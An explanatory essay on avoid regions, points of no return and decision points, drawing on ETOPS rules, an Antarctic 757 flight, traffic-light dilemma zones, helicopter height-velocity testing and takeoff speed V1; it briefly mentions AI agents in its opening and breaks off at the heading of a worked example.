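# Operating where no fallback exists: avoid regions and points of no return

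## What it means to have no fallback

Some operations pass through states in which one failure leaves no safe way out. A helicopter hovering at 100 feet may be unable to land safely if its engine stops. An airliner late in its takeoff run may be going too fast to stop on the remaining runway. Aviation and traffic engineers have worked out methods for dealing with such states, and designers of automated vehicles have developed their own. The same problem now arises for AI agents that carry out a long plan in segments, each approved before it runs.

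A crew can pass through a state with no fallback hundreds of times and learn nothing about it from the outcome, because usually nothing fails. Planners therefore have to look for these states beforehand and ask what anyone could still do if something broke there.

A *fallback* is an action still available after a named failure that brings the system to an acceptably safe, though not necessarily comfortable, state. The European Union's air safety agency, EASA, sets the worst tolerable case as a "safe forced landing", which its *Annex I Definitions for terms used in Annexes II to VIII* defines as an unavoidable landing or ditching with a reasonable expectation that nobody on board or on the surface gets hurt. A helicopter that ends up in the sea with everyone unharmed has used a fallback. For driving, *The Field of Safe Motion*, by Johnson, Engström and Victor, uses the term "out" for a collision-free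 escape route. Whether a driver has an out at any given moment depends on what the driver can physically do and what other road users might foreseeably do.

The words "named failure" matter because the same state can have a fallback for one failure and none for another. A twin-engined jet in mid-ocean can fly on if one engine stops, but if its cargo catches fire, the crew has only as long as the suppression system lasts. The American rules for flights far from a suitable airport, known as ETOPS, therefore base the limit on the system that runs out first. For flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Considering time-limited systems in planning ETOPS alternates* bars an airline from counting an airport as a diversion field if reaching it would take longer than that system's approved time minus 15 minutes. A system approved for 195 minutes thus allows a diversion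 of up to 180 minutes.

The most limiting system is typically cargo fire suppression, according to AeroSavvy's *Significant Changes* (2015). On routes beyond 180 minutes, planners calculate the fire diversion at normal cruising speed and the diversions for other time-limited systems at the slower speed of a jet on one engine. A point over the ocean can therefore be within only one of the two resulting distances.

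### Irreversible actions, points of no return and avoid regions

People often run these three together, and the confusion leads them to worry about the wrong moments.

An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo or adequately compensate for. Irreversibility alone does not make a state dangerous. A flight cannot recover the fuel it burns, but over a country full of airfields it always has a landing within reach.

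A *point of no return* is the last moment when it is still safe to turn back or stop. The phrase comes from air navigation, where it marked the place after which an aircraft no longer had enough fuel to return. Continuing past this point may be safe. The pilots' association AOPA points out that an airliner at this point is usually much closer to its destination than to its departure airport, so the crew would rarely want to turn back.

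At a well-planned point of no return, the crew exchanges one fallback for another. British fuel rules provide an example in flights to isolated aerodromes, which are too far from any other aerodrome for a jet to carry diversion fuel in the usual way. Under the CAA's *AMC7 CAT.OP.MPA.182 Fuel or energy scheme*, the flight plan has to specify the point, and the jet has to carry enough fuel for whichever option the crew takes there, either continuing to the destination with fuel for two hours' flying above it or diverting to an en-route alternate with fuel for at least 30 minutes' holding. After the point, the crew can no longer divert but can wait above the destination. The CAA's *Isolated Aerodrome Approval Compliance Statement and Checklist* still treats such flights as riskier than flights that have an alternate near the destination.

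An *avoid region* is a set of operating states in which a specified failure would leave no fallback, because neither stopping nor continuing would be safe. A helicopter's height-velocity diagram shows one such region as combinations of height and airspeed.

Crash researchers use "point of no return" in another sense. Spitzhüttl and Liers define it in *Calculation of the Point of No Return (PONR) from Real-World Accidents* as the instant after which no braking, steering or acceleration can prevent a collision. They find it by replaying reconstructed German accidents in simulation. Harm is certain by that instant, whereas in an avoid region nothing has failed yet and most passages through it end safely.

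On 7 October 2013, a Royal New Zealand Air Force Boeing 757 left Christchurch for Pegasus Field, an ice runway in Antarctica, with 130 people on board and too little fuel to fly there and back without refuelling. According to New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC), the crew had two points of safe return. They reached the first at 12:44. It assumed a loss of cabin pressure, which would force the aircraft to fly home at low altitude and burn more fuel. They reached the second, for a return at normal altitude, at 13:25. Between the two, the crew could still turn back because of bad weather, but not if they also lost cabin pressure.

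The weather reports met the criteria, so the crew gave up the option of turning back and continued towards the airfield. At 13:45 they learned that fog had begun to form over it. No other runway in Antarctica was a safe alternative for a 757. Their first approach failed. They circled for nearly two hours and made a second, which also failed. On the third attempt they saw the runway lights from about 110 feet and landed safely in a near-whiteout.

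Crossing the point of no return put the aircraft in an avoid region for one failure, the loss of visibility at Pegasus Field, though the crossing did no harm in itself. The aircraft was planned to stay in that region from 13:25 until its expected arrival at 14:37. That hour and twelve minutes was the planned *exposure time*, the period in which no fallback would be available if the failure occurred. The British two-hour reserve would not have been enough, because the fog began to clear only more than three and a half hours after the aircraft was due, about an hour and a half after it had landed.

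Two details in the TAIC account clarify what it means to have no fallback. A Canadian Twin Otter met the same fog that afternoon, but it had skis, so it diverted to a snow airfield 17 km away. The avoid region therefore depended on the 757 as well as the weather. In 1993, a New Zealand Hercules was past its own point of safe return, with the weather worsening at McMurdo, when it followed an Italian aircraft to an airstrip that the New Zealand crew had not known existed. The crew was lucky, because a planner cannot count an escape that the crew does not know about.

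### The stop set and the go set

After the named failure, the operator can still stop or turn back safely from any state in the *stop set*, and can carry on safely to the end from any state in the *go set*. The point of no return is the edge of the stop set, and the avoid region consists of every state outside both sets.

If the states from which an operator can safely stop overlap with those from which they can safely continue, the operator can choose either option within the overlap. If the two sets only just meet, a single decision point separates them, and the operator stops before that point and continues after it. V1, the decision speed in an airliner's takeoff, is based on this idea. If there is a gap between the sets, an operator crossing it can do neither safely until they reach the other side.

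European helicopter rules distinguish between having a fallback and having no guaranteed fallback. EASA defines the take-off decision point as one from which a pilot who has recognised an engine failure may either reject the takeoff or safely continue it. EASA's *Guidance Material (GM) to Annex I* (2019) defines exposure time as the period in which the helicopter's performance on its remaining power, in still air, guarantees neither a safe forced landing nor a safe continuation.

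Robotics researchers developed a similar idea. In *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways*, Pek, Koschi and colleagues (2017) mark two places on a vehicle's planned path, a Point of No Return and a Point of Guaranteed Arrival, and call the stretch between them a safety-critical passageway. In *A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios*, Müller and Buchholz (2019) apply this to a car joining a main road. Up to the first point, the car can stop at the yield line. Between the two points no fail-safe trajectory exists, so their planner lets the car proceed only when the remaining risk is low enough.

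### The yellow light

The simplest worked case is a driver approaching a traffic light. The change from green to yellow plays the role of the named failure, because it rules out the original plan of driving through on green. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) asked whether a law-abiding driver could then be unable either to stop safely or to clear the intersection legally. Their answer depends on two distances.

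The first is the distance a driver needs to stop. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking *a*:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The second is the farthest distance from which the driver can clear the junction before red without speeding up. If the yellow lasts *Y* seconds and the car must cover a length *W*, the width of the junction plus the length of the car:

clearing distance = *vY* − *W*

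Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the driver takes 1 second to react and brakes at 3 m/s², and the car needs 20 m to clear the junction. The car travels 20 m before the driver reacts and another 66.7 m while braking, so it needs 86.7 m to stop. During a 3-second yellow it can travel 60 m at its current speed, so it can clear the junction only if it is within 60 − 20 = 40 m of the line when the light changes. A driver between 40 and 86.7 m from the line can neither stop before it nor clear the junction in time. Gazis and his co-authors named this stretch the dilemma zone.

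Setting the two distances equal gives the shortest yellow that closes the gap:

*Y* = *t* + *v*/2*a* + *W*/*v*

Here that is 1 + 3.33 + 1 = 5.33 seconds. The same car meets quite different situations as the yellow grows:

| Yellow | Can clear from within | Can stop from beyond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 40 m | 86.7 m | gap of 46.7 m |
| 4 s | 60 m | 86.7 m | gap of 26.7 m |
| 5.33 s | 86.7 m | 86.7 m | the sets meet |
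| 6 s | 100 m | 86.7 m | overlap of 13.3 m |

At 20 m/s the car crosses the 46.7 m gap in 2.33 seconds, which is also how much too short a 3-second yellow is. Every car on that road spends those 2.33 seconds without a fallback, but only the few drivers who see the light change during that time find out.

Real yellow lights were often too short. Gazis and colleagues timed the lights at several junctions and calculated how long each approach's yellow needed to be under four combinations of reaction time and braking. On thirteen of the fifteen approaches with a calculated requirement, the yellow was shorter than even the lowest of the four, which assumed very hard braking. They had also heard of a California driver ticketed at a light whose yellow lasted about 1.5 seconds.

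The driver can sometimes get through by accelerating, but a driver already at the speed limit would have to break the law, and if the yellow is short enough, even full power won't clear the junction in time. Slowing down has limited benefit because a slower car stops sooner but takes longer to clear the junction. In the example above, the required yellow is at least about 4.65 seconds at any steady speed.

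The size of the gap also depends on what counts as an acceptable way out. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a set of driving tests for automated cars, classes a stop at a yellow light as normal if it needs braking of no more than 3.0 m/s², assertive up to 4.5 and aggressive beyond that. If braking of 4.5 m/s² is allowed in the example, with the same road and car, the stopping distance falls to 64.4 m and the gap shrinks by roughly half.

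The definition of success matters just as much. In *Optimal Driving Under Traffic Signal Uncertainty* (2022), the car need only enter the junction before red, and the yellow is long enough when the set of positions and speeds that permit neither entering in time nor stopping is empty. By that rule 4.33 seconds is enough here. The car still needs another second to get clear, and something has to protect it. Many American jurisdictions do this with a short interval in which the light stays red before cross traffic gets the right of way, according to Kittelson's *How long should a yellow light be?*

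Kittelson reports that most American agencies still use some form of the 1960 model, although it assumes constant speed, braking and reaction time and was derived for cars going straight through. National guidance keeps yellow lights between 3 and 6 seconds. Longer yellows reduce the number of cars a junction can handle, and some engineers fear that drivers who know the junction will treat the extra time as more green. *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals*, an early field study of five intersections, did not support that fear, though Kittelson regards the literature as unsettled.

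Eliminating the physical dilemma zone does not make the decision easy. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), a paper on predicting what drivers do at yellow lights, distinguishes this zone from an "indecision zone", the stretch in which between 10% and 90% of drivers stop. The physical zone depends on speeds, distances and timing, while the indecision zone depends on how people choose and can persist where both options are safe. A driver may then brake while the one behind keeps going.

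A traffic engineer can often remove the gap by changing one number. In many other operations, no single change will do this, so planners have to work through a series of tasks in order. They find the region first, because they need to know where the stop set ends before they can place a decision point. They then set the decision point and reduce the exposure beyond it by shrinking the region or getting through it faster. On the day, the people in charge must decide whether to cross, using the information they have by then. Someone with the authority must also accept the remaining risk or refuse the operation.

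## Mapping the region: the helicopter height-velocity diagram

Nearly every helicopter flight manual contains a chart of the avoid region, so pilots rarely have to work it out. This chart, the *height-velocity diagram*, plots height above the ground against airspeed and shades the combinations from which a pilot cannot be sure of landing safely after an engine failure. Pilots also call it the dead man's curve, as Kumar explains in *Understanding ‘The Dead Man’s Curve’* (2021).

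### What happens when the engine stops

A rotor holds a helicopter up by driving air downwards, which takes continuous power. When the engine stops, drag immediately starts to slow the blades. How fast they slow depends on the rotor's inertia and the torque it was absorbing when the engine stopped.

The energy stored in the rotor lasts only a few seconds. *An Analysis of the Helicopter Height Velocity Diagram* (Hanley and DeVore, 1968) combines flight tests of three single-engine helicopters by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The first helicopter weighed up to 2,850 lb and had a 220-horsepower engine. Based on its inertia and speed, the rotor held about 490,000 foot-pounds of energy, enough to replace the engine's continuous power for about four seconds. The same calculation gives about 2 seconds for the second helicopter and 2.6 for the third. The pilot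 cannot use all of this energy, because blades that turn too slowly stall and lose lift.

The pilot therefore first lowers the collective, the lever that sets the pitch of all the blades together. Flatter blades meet less drag, and as the helicopter sinks, the air coming up through the rotor keeps it turning. This is called autorotation, and it uses up height. The pilot also lowers the nose to gain airspeed. Near the ground, the pilot raises the nose again in a flare, which slows the descent and speeds up the rotor. The pilot then raises the collective, which uses the rotor's energy to produce a last burst of lift that cushions the landing.

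*An Evaluation of the Height Velocity Diagram* (Hanley, DeVore and Martin, 1966) includes the test pilot's account of doing this in the third helicopter, a large Sikorsky S-58. Starting from the upper part of the diagram, he pushed the collective firmly to its bottom stop while nosing the helicopter over with a large forward movement of the stick. At flare height he pulled the stick back abruptly, and he began to raise the collective as the flare peaked. He touched down tail wheel first and reached full collective just before the main wheels hit. If the blades stalled badly during the landing, he had one or two seconds before impact, too little time to reason about what to do.

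Height, airspeed and rotor speed are all stores of energy, and dividing the total by the helicopter's weight expresses it in feet of height:

energy per pound = *h* + *v*²/2*g* + *I*Ω²/2*W*

Here *h* is height, *v* is airspeed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *I* is the rotor's inertia, Ω is its speed of rotation and *W* is the helicopter's weight. The kinetic energy of flying at 40 mph is equivalent to about 53 ft of height. The energy in the first test helicopter's rotor was equivalent to about 172 ft at full weight.

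Total energy alone does not explain the diagram. A helicopter hovering at 100 ft has more energy than one hovering at 5 ft, yet its occupants are in far more danger. Height helps only if the pilot has time to turn it into airspeed and rotor speed.

### Why the region has its shape

If the engine fails in a hover at about 10 ft or below, the pilot has no time to lower the collective fully and does not need to, because the rotor already has enough energy for a safe landing. The pilot holds the collective where it is or lowers it slightly, then raises it as the helicopter settles.

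Kumar explains why both ways of descending from 100 ft can fail. If the helicopter descends vertically, the rotor may not have enough energy to slow it to a speed the landing gear can withstand. If the pilot dives for airspeed, the helicopter may reach the ground before it is moving fast enough for a flare to work. An object in free fall covers 100 ft in 2.5 seconds. The S-58 came close to free fall at first, since its vertical acceleration usually changed by 0.7 to 1.0 g after the pilot cut the throttle.

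A pilot hovering several hundred feet up has room to dive, flare and cushion the landing. At zero airspeed, the avoid region is therefore a band of heights, with safe hovering above and below it.

The band narrows as forward speed rises. The upper boundary comes down because a pilot who already has some airspeed needs less height to gain the rest, and the lower boundary goes up. They meet at the "knee" of the curve, at what engineers call the critical speed and critical height. Above the critical speed, the pilot can land after an engine failure from any height, except in a separate region close to the ground at high speed.

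In that low, fast region the helicopter has plenty of energy but very little room. The pilot may hit the ground at high speed or have to climb sharply to lose some speed first. The FAA programme did not test this region. *An Investigation of the Helicopter Height-Velocity Diagram* (Pegg, 1968) gives the reason: weight and air density are probably the least important of the many factors that shape it.

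A single-engine helicopter cannot fly on after an engine failure, so its go set is empty. Its avoid region is therefore every state from which the pilot cannot land safely.

### Finding the edge in flight

The FAA chose three helicopters that differed widely in size, rotor inertia and disk loading (weight divided by the area the rotor sweeps).

| | Helicopter 1 | Helicopter 2 | Helicopter 3 (S-58) |
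|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight | 2,850 lb | 1,670 lb | 13,000 lb |
| Main test weights | 2,415, 2,650 and 2,850 lb | 1,450 and 1,600 lb | 9,100, 10,100 and 11,100 lb |
| Rotor disk area | 1,083 ft² | 503 ft² | 2,460 ft² |
| Disk loading at maximum weight | 2.63 lb/ft² | 3.32 lb/ft² | 5.28 lb/ft² |
| Rotor inertia | 710 slug-ft² | 140 slug-ft² | 5,800 slug-ft² |

The crews flew the three helicopters at sites from about sea level upwards. Engineers describe how thin the air is by its density altitude, the height in a standard atmosphere at which the air would be equally thin. A hot day raises it. Helicopter 1's engine kept its power at altitude, and its tests reached a density altitude of about 10,000 ft. The other two lacked the power to fly at their heavier weights from the highest sites.

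In the S-58 programme, each usable point on the diagram took about eight test runs. Between September 1965 and February 1966, the pilot flew 1,044 runs at three Californian airfields. On each run he held a steady height and speed, often by matching the speed of a car on the ground, then closed the throttle and landed without power. He changed the height or speed slightly between runs until he judged that he could not land safely from a worse starting point.

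The pilot could touch down at any forward speed. He judged whether he had reached the limit by how much rotor speed and airspeed he had left and how hard the helicopter had landed. He was at the limit if he had used all the available energy and the landing load was near the design limit. At some points the blades stalled first. At others, near the knee, the helicopter could not pitch down and up again quickly enough for him to use its remaining energy.

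The boundary therefore depended on judgment as well as physics. The measurements were also sensitive to wind and airspeed. Hanley and colleagues stopped tests at hover and very low speeds when the wind exceeded 2 mph, and all tests when it exceeded 5 mph. Near the limit, changing the starting airspeed by 2 mph significantly changed the landing loads. The pilot had the most trouble along the upper boundary, where he was too far from the car to judge his speed relative to it and did not know the wind at his own height.

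Every test started from steady, level flight. Starting from an accelerating climb would have been more realistic for the lower boundary, which a helicopter passes during takeoff, but the engineers rejected this because it introduced too many variables and raised concerns about safety and cost.

### What a second of delay does

The basic tests assumed a pilot who reacted instantly. For comparison, the crews repeated some landings from the knee and the upper boundary, waiting one second between closing the throttle and lowering the collective. The S-58 pilot counted the second aloud and was accurate to within about two-tenths of a second.

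The delay pushed the upper boundary towards higher speeds but left the shape of the curve much the same. The rotor slowed during that second, so the helicopter responded less readily when the pilot tried to dive. He also had to flare more gently to avoid stalling the blades, so he probably began the flare higher. The effect mattered most near the knee, where he had the least time.

The crews did not test the delay below the knee. A helicopter at 15 ft may be on the ground in less than a second.

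A designer cannot predict the height-velocity diagram from rotor inertia alone. Inertia resists the loss of rotor speed, so a heavier rotor might give the pilot more time to react, and an early test of helicopter 1 suggested this. But the S-58's upper boundary moved much like that of the light, low-inertia helicopter 2, and its rotor lost the largest percentage of its speed despite having the most inertia per pound of weight. Hanley and DeVore found no pattern linking inertia to critical speed. These results do not show that inertia is useless, because the three helicopters differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

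### One curve for three helicopters

The diagrams for different weights and altitudes looked like stretched copies of one another, and the resemblance held across all three helicopters. Hanley and DeVore at the FAA used this similarity to reduce the measurements to a single curve, as did Pegg at NASA.

The method requires the low hover height, the high hover height, and the height and airspeed of the knee, where the airspeed is called the critical speed. It divides every other airspeed by the critical speed and expresses each height on the boundary as a fraction of the vertical distance to the knee, measured down from the high hover for the upper boundary and up from the low hover for the lower one. On these scales, the points from all three helicopters fall close to one curve, so an engineer who knows the two hover points and the knee can use the curve to draw the rest of the diagram.

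The height of the knee hardly changes. It ranged from 90 to 100 ft for helicopter 1, from 80 to 100 ft for helicopter 2 and from 90 to 110 ft for the S-58. Pegg uses 95 ft, and Hanley and DeVore use 100 ft at maximum weight and sea level. A hover at 100 ft is therefore at the height where the region is widest and a pilot needs the most airspeed to be safe.

The critical speed changes a good deal more. It rises in a straight line with weight, and the slope depends on the size of the rotor. When Hanley and DeVore multiplied each helicopter's slope by its disk area, they got 22.48, 22.64 and 22.75, which are almost identical. Their rule uses the average:

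increase in critical speed (mph) = 22.6 × increase in weight (lb) ÷ disk area (ft²)

Each extra pound per square foot of disk loading adds 22.6 mph to the critical speed. Increasing helicopter 1's weight from 2,415 to 2,850 lb adds 435 lb over a disk of 1,083 ft², or 0.40 lb/ft², which raises its critical speed by about 9 mph. A 200 lb passenger would add 9 mph to the critical speed of the small helicopter 2, but less than 2 mph to that of the S-58.

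Thin air has a similar effect. The critical speed rose by 1.6 mph per 1,000 ft of density altitude in helicopter 1, 2.5 mph in helicopter 2 and 2.3 mph in the S-58. The engineers found no formula relating these figures, so they recommended using the highest, 2.5 mph, for any conventional single-rotor helicopter.

The high hover height follows from the critical speed. With speed in mph and height in feet, Hanley and DeVore fitted one line to all three helicopters:

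high hover height = 200 + 0.1336 × (critical speed)²

Suppose helicopter 1 has a critical speed of 30 mph at its lightest test weight at sea level. That starting figure is only for illustration, but the rules then give the rest:

| Weight and density altitude | Critical speed | Lowest safe high hover |
|---|---|---|
| 2,415 lb, sea level | 30 mph | 320 ft |
| 2,850 lb, sea level | 39 mph | 404 ft |
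| 2,850 lb, 5,000 ft | 52 mph | 555 ft |

A pilot hovering at 350 ft would be above the region in the first case and inside it in the other two. The last row uses the cautious figure of 2.5 mph per 1,000 ft. With helicopter 1's own figure of 1.6, the critical speed would be 47 mph and the safe hover height about 496 ft.

The general curve gives the boundaries between these points. In the second case, with a low hover height of 10 ft and the knee at 100 ft, the region extends from about 15 to 300 ft at half the critical speed and from about 46 to 173 ft at nine-tenths of it. The remaining 127 ft range narrows to zero over the last 4 mph.

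The low hover height varies little, from roughly 5 to 20 ft across all the tests. Hanley and DeVore recommend 10 ft at maximum weight and sea level, minus 1 ft for each 1,000 ft of density altitude.

These rules let a manufacturer measure one critical speed and calculate diagrams for other weights and altitudes, which spares test pilots many dangerous landings. Hanley and DeVore concluded that the rules would fit any conventional single-rotor helicopter, which is a broad claim to base on three machines, even ones chosen for their differences. Pegg more carefully limits the results to disk loadings of roughly 2.5 to 5 lb/ft² and density altitudes up to 11,000 ft, and warns that stall and other aerodynamic effects matter more beyond the tested conditions.

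### From test pilots to ordinary pilots

The curves from these tests show the smallest region that an expert could achieve. The pilots knew when the engine was about to stop, had practised the landing many times and had a prepared course in front of them. Pegg warns against putting such curves in flight manuals as limits for the average pilot.

Hanley and DeVore proposed making the diagram for a manual by starting from a critical speed measured with the one-second delay and adding a further margin for the average pilot, but they did not say how large that margin should be. Someone flying with ordinary technique would then spot-check the result.

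At the time, manufacturers already used a one-second delay for the upper boundary of a manual's diagram and none for the lower. The FAA's current guidance on meeting the standards for smaller helicopters is *Certification of Normal Category Rotorcraft* (2008). The regulation on the diagram does not set a delay. The nearest figure in the Code of Federal Regulations concerns a related question, whether the helicopter stays controllable after a power failure. In cruise, the manufacturer must allow at least one second or a normal pilot's reaction time, whichever is longer, and in any other condition at least the normal reaction time. The wording is the same for larger helicopters.

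Kumar says regulators typically require a design to tolerate a two-second reaction delay, twice the American figure for cruise. Even a one-second delay moved the boundary noticeably in the FAA tests, so diagrams based on different delays are not directly comparable. A planner who needs to know how much reaction time a chart allows should ask the manufacturer.

### When the diagram is a limit

American rules divide helicopters into two classes. Part 27 covers the normal category, with a maximum weight of 7,000 lb and up to nine passenger seats. Part 29 covers the transport category, which includes larger helicopters.

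Section 27.87 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 27—Airworthiness Standards* requires a manufacturer to establish a height-velocity envelope if any combination of height and forward speed, including a hover, would prevent a safe landing after the specified failure. For a single-engine helicopter, that failure is a complete loss of power. The envelope must cover altitudes from sea level to the helicopter's maximum altitude or a density altitude of 7,000 ft, whichever is lower.

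For these smaller helicopters, the diagram provides information, and entering the shaded area does not in itself break an operating limit. When the FAA (2008) revised the standards, it agreed to remove the word "limiting" from the title of section 27.87 after a commenter objected to it, because manufacturers publish the envelope as performance information. The Code of Federal Regulations still uses the word in the text of that section and in its rule on flight manuals, which requires enough information to determine the "limiting height-velocity envelope".

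The rule for transport helicopters, Section 29.87 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Height-velocity envelope*), is stricter. It requires the manufacturer to cover every combination of pressure altitude and temperature approved for takeoff and landing, with no cut-off at 7,000 ft.

The diagram is a binding limit for Category A helicopters, which have multiple engines isolated from one another so that one failure should not stop them all. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limiting height-velocity envelope* requires the manufacturer to establish the unsafe range of heights at each speed, along with other relevant information such as the kind of landing surface. In practice the limit may not restrict the crew much, because according to Kumar, a Category A helicopter has no height-velocity restriction while it follows the takeoff and landing charts and profiles approved for that category.

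Even when the diagram is provided only as information, it affects how manufacturers test a helicopter. Part 27 requires a takeoff technique that allows a safe landing at any point along the path if an engine fails. For transport helicopters in Category B, which do not have to meet all the Category A requirements, the Code of Federal Regulations requires landing speeds that avoid the critical areas of the diagram. A pilot who follows the published techniques should therefore stay out of the region on an ordinary takeoff or landing. Work that requires a high hover can put the helicopter inside the region, and separate operating rules govern who may plan to do it.

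### What changes with a second engine

Unlike the diagram for a single-engine helicopter, the diagram for a twin usually assumes that one engine stops and the other keeps running. Under part 27, the manufacturer can use this assumption only if the engines are isolated from one another. The manufacturer must also assume that the remaining engine delivers no more than its minimum specified power, in the worst approved combination of temperature and altitude up to the 7,000 ft ceiling.

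When one engine of a twin-engine helicopter fails, the control system can let the other run hotter than usual for a while to produce extra power. Depending on height and speed, the pilot may be able to land under partial power, abandon the takeoff, or accelerate and fly away. A twin-engine helicopter can therefore have a go set where a single-engine one has none, and its avoid region can be much smaller.

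It also has more versions of the diagram, because the power to spare depends on weight, altitude, temperature, which emergency rating the engine can use, and whether the crew is drawing air from the engine for systems such as anti-icing. The manual for the Leonardo AW139, a medium twin, has a separate chart for weights above 14,110 lb. A crew reading the wrong chart may think it has a fallback when it does not.

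The usual height-velocity diagram for a twin-engine helicopter does not cover the loss of both engines. Kumar considers this very rare but lists several possible causes, including contaminated fuel, fuel starvation, mishandled controls and the failure of a shaft that both engines drive. Manufacturers can model a complete loss of power in medium and heavy twins, but they seldom test it because the tests are too dangerous.

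Part 27 requires that a pilot be able to land a multi-engine helicopter safely after a complete power failure in normal operating conditions. Under part 29, a helicopter that lacks the required engine isolation must have a height-velocity envelope for complete power failure. Even so, a twin-engine helicopter can hover outside its published region and have no fallback if both engines stop. Its crew has to know whether the chart is based on the failure of one engine or both before relying on the area outside that region.

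### Other failures and poor landing sites

Tail rotor failure is a separate danger. The tail rotor stops the fuselage from spinning opposite to the main rotor, and if it fails in a hover, the helicopter can reach an extreme attitude within seconds. The pilot may have to shut down the engine and land in autorotation, so the height-velocity diagram seems relevant.

Adam Lowes, the chief helicopter flight test instructor at Canada's International Test Pilots School, told Kumar that the height-velocity diagram may not apply after a tail-rotor failure. Height-velocity tests allow the helicopter to touch down with forward speed, which the pilot can do only with directional control. A helicopter turning as it lands may not withstand the same touchdown. The diagram also doesn't allow for the time a pilot needs to recognise a tail-rotor failure and respond. Kumar thinks the diagram could give a crew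 with a failed tail rotor a false sense of safety.

A safe landing also depends on the ground. The AW139 manual specifies a landing on a "smooth, level and hard surface". Some of the 1960s landings were on rougher ground, including unpaved strips with rocks just below the soil, but the pilots still had a known place to land. A helicopter hovering over forest or a steep hillside may be outside the shaded area and still have nowhere to land. Moving to a better site uses height and speed that the diagram assumes are available for the landing. The manual for the Sikorsky SH-60, a naval twin, warns that manoeuvring excessively to reach a landing area, or recognising the failure late, reduces the chance of a safe touchdown.

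Wind can also remove the margin without the pilot knowing. If the headwind is weaker near the ground than at the hovering height, the helicopter loses airspeed on the way down, and some of the energy for the flare. Leaving a column of rising air has a similar effect. The test crews limited such errors by waiting for nearly still air, which a crew on an urgent job may not be able to do.

### Work inside the region

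Some jobs put a helicopter in the shaded area because they require it to hover or fly slowly. A rescue crew has to hover while it hoists someone up, and crews maintaining power lines or fitting marker balls to them have to stay beside the wires. Helicopters also hover to pick up loads slung beneath them and to let engineers measure rotor balance. These jobs can expose a crew for much longer than a quick takeoff through the region, which may take only a few seconds.

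Anti-submarine helicopters spend long periods hovering in the avoid region while using a sonar device lowered into the sea on a cable. Their hover height can be a compromise between the heights at which the sonar works best and those that give the crew the best chance of surviving an engine failure. Kumar reports that the Indian Navy's Westland Sea King Mk 42B hovers at 50 ft for this work and the Russian Kamov Ka-28 at about 75 ft. He also names the Sea King as the exception among helicopters because its flight manual has no height-velocity diagram.

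## Setting the decision point: the takeoff speed V1

Some helicopter crews have to work inside an avoid region, but planners can usually arrange an airliner's takeoff so that losing one engine never leaves the crew without a fallback. In well under a minute, the crew goes from being able to stop to being able to fly. Planners limit the aircraft's weight and fix in advance a speed, V1, at which the crew's response to an engine failure changes from stopping to continuing.

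### What V1 means

eCFR's *§ 1.2 Abbreviations and symbols*, part of the online edition of the US federal code, gives V1 a two-part definition. It is the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop the aircraft within the accelerate-stop distance. It is also the minimum speed at which, after the critical engine has failed, the pilot can continue and reach the required height within the takeoff distance. The critical engine is the one whose failure does the most harm.

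V1 therefore has to lie in both the stop set and the go set. If the two sets have no speed in common, no speed can serve as V1.

A pilot who is going to stop must start applying the brakes, reducing thrust or deploying the speed brakes by V1. The pilot therefore has to notice the problem and make the decision before then, even though V1's common name, "takeoff decision speed", suggests that the pilot starts to weigh the options on reaching it.

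People have long been confused about what V1 means. The FAA's *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998), which set out the present stopping rules, lists three names that people had used for it: critical engine failure speed, engine failure recognition speed and takeoff decision speed. These names describe different moments in the same emergency. On the advice of American accident investigators, the FAA had proposed to define "takeoff decision speed", but the comments it received showed how little people agreed on what V1 was for.

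The two-part definition replaced the old name, "takeoff decision speed", but the old name remained in everyday use. Lacagnina (2011), in *High Time to Redefine V1*, found it in recent publications by the FAA and by accident investigators in four countries. He thought the current definition was too long to be useful and petitioned the FAA to call V1 the "takeoff action speed". Two years later, nobody had commented on his petition.

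### Calculating the two distances

The manufacturer starts by assuming that the critical engine fails at a particular speed, called VEF. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 25.107* (2024) requires VEF to be at least the minimum speed at which the pilot can control the aircraft on the ground with that engine dead. If the engine fails below that minimum speed, the pilot cannot continue the takeoff, however long the runway is.

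The remaining engines keep accelerating the aircraft while the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. V1 must therefore be at least VEF plus the speed gained between the failure and the pilot's first action in the stopping tests.

The *accelerate-stop distance* then has four parts, which the FAA sets out in section 25.109:

1. the distance to accelerate from a standstill to VEF on all engines
2. the distance to accelerate from VEF to the highest speed reached, if the pilot takes the first action at V1
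3. the distance to brake to a full stop
4. the distance the aircraft would travel in two seconds at V1

Crews also stop for reasons other than engine failure, so the manufacturer repeats the calculation with every engine running and uses the longer distance. On a dry runway, the calculation leaves out reverse thrust, although most crews would use it. The FAA excluded reverse thrust to offset conditions that lengthen a stop, such as hot or dragging brakes. It also requires the manufacturer to assume fully worn brakes. Under its section 25.105, the takeoff data can include at most half of any headwind and must include at least one and a half times any tailwind.

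The definition of the two seconds has changed. Before 1978, manufacturers added one second between each of the pilot's three actions: reducing power, applying the brakes and raising the spoilers. For designs submitted after that, they had to assume that the aircraft kept accelerating for two seconds beyond V1 before the pilot did anything. In 1998 the FAA replaced this requirement with a shorter allowance, the distance covered in two seconds at a constant V1.

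The FAA argued that the 1978 rule did not match pilots' training, which teaches them to have begun stopping by V1. It also had a commercial reason, because older designs still in production were exempt from the rule and could carry more from the same runway than newer competitors. Pilots and the Canadian and Dutch authorities opposed the change unless the new standards also applied to existing aircraft. One group of commenters argued that the rules left an average pilot too little time. The FAA replied that its new requirements for worn brakes and wet runways made up for the shorter allowance. It did not apply them retroactively, so the margin behind a published V1 depends partly on when the manufacturer applied for approval of the design.

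For a dry runway, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the distance needed to continue, called the takeoff distance, as the longer of two figures. One is the distance from the start of the roll to a height of 35 ft if the critical engine fails at VEF. The other is 115% of the distance to the same height with all engines running.

### A worked example

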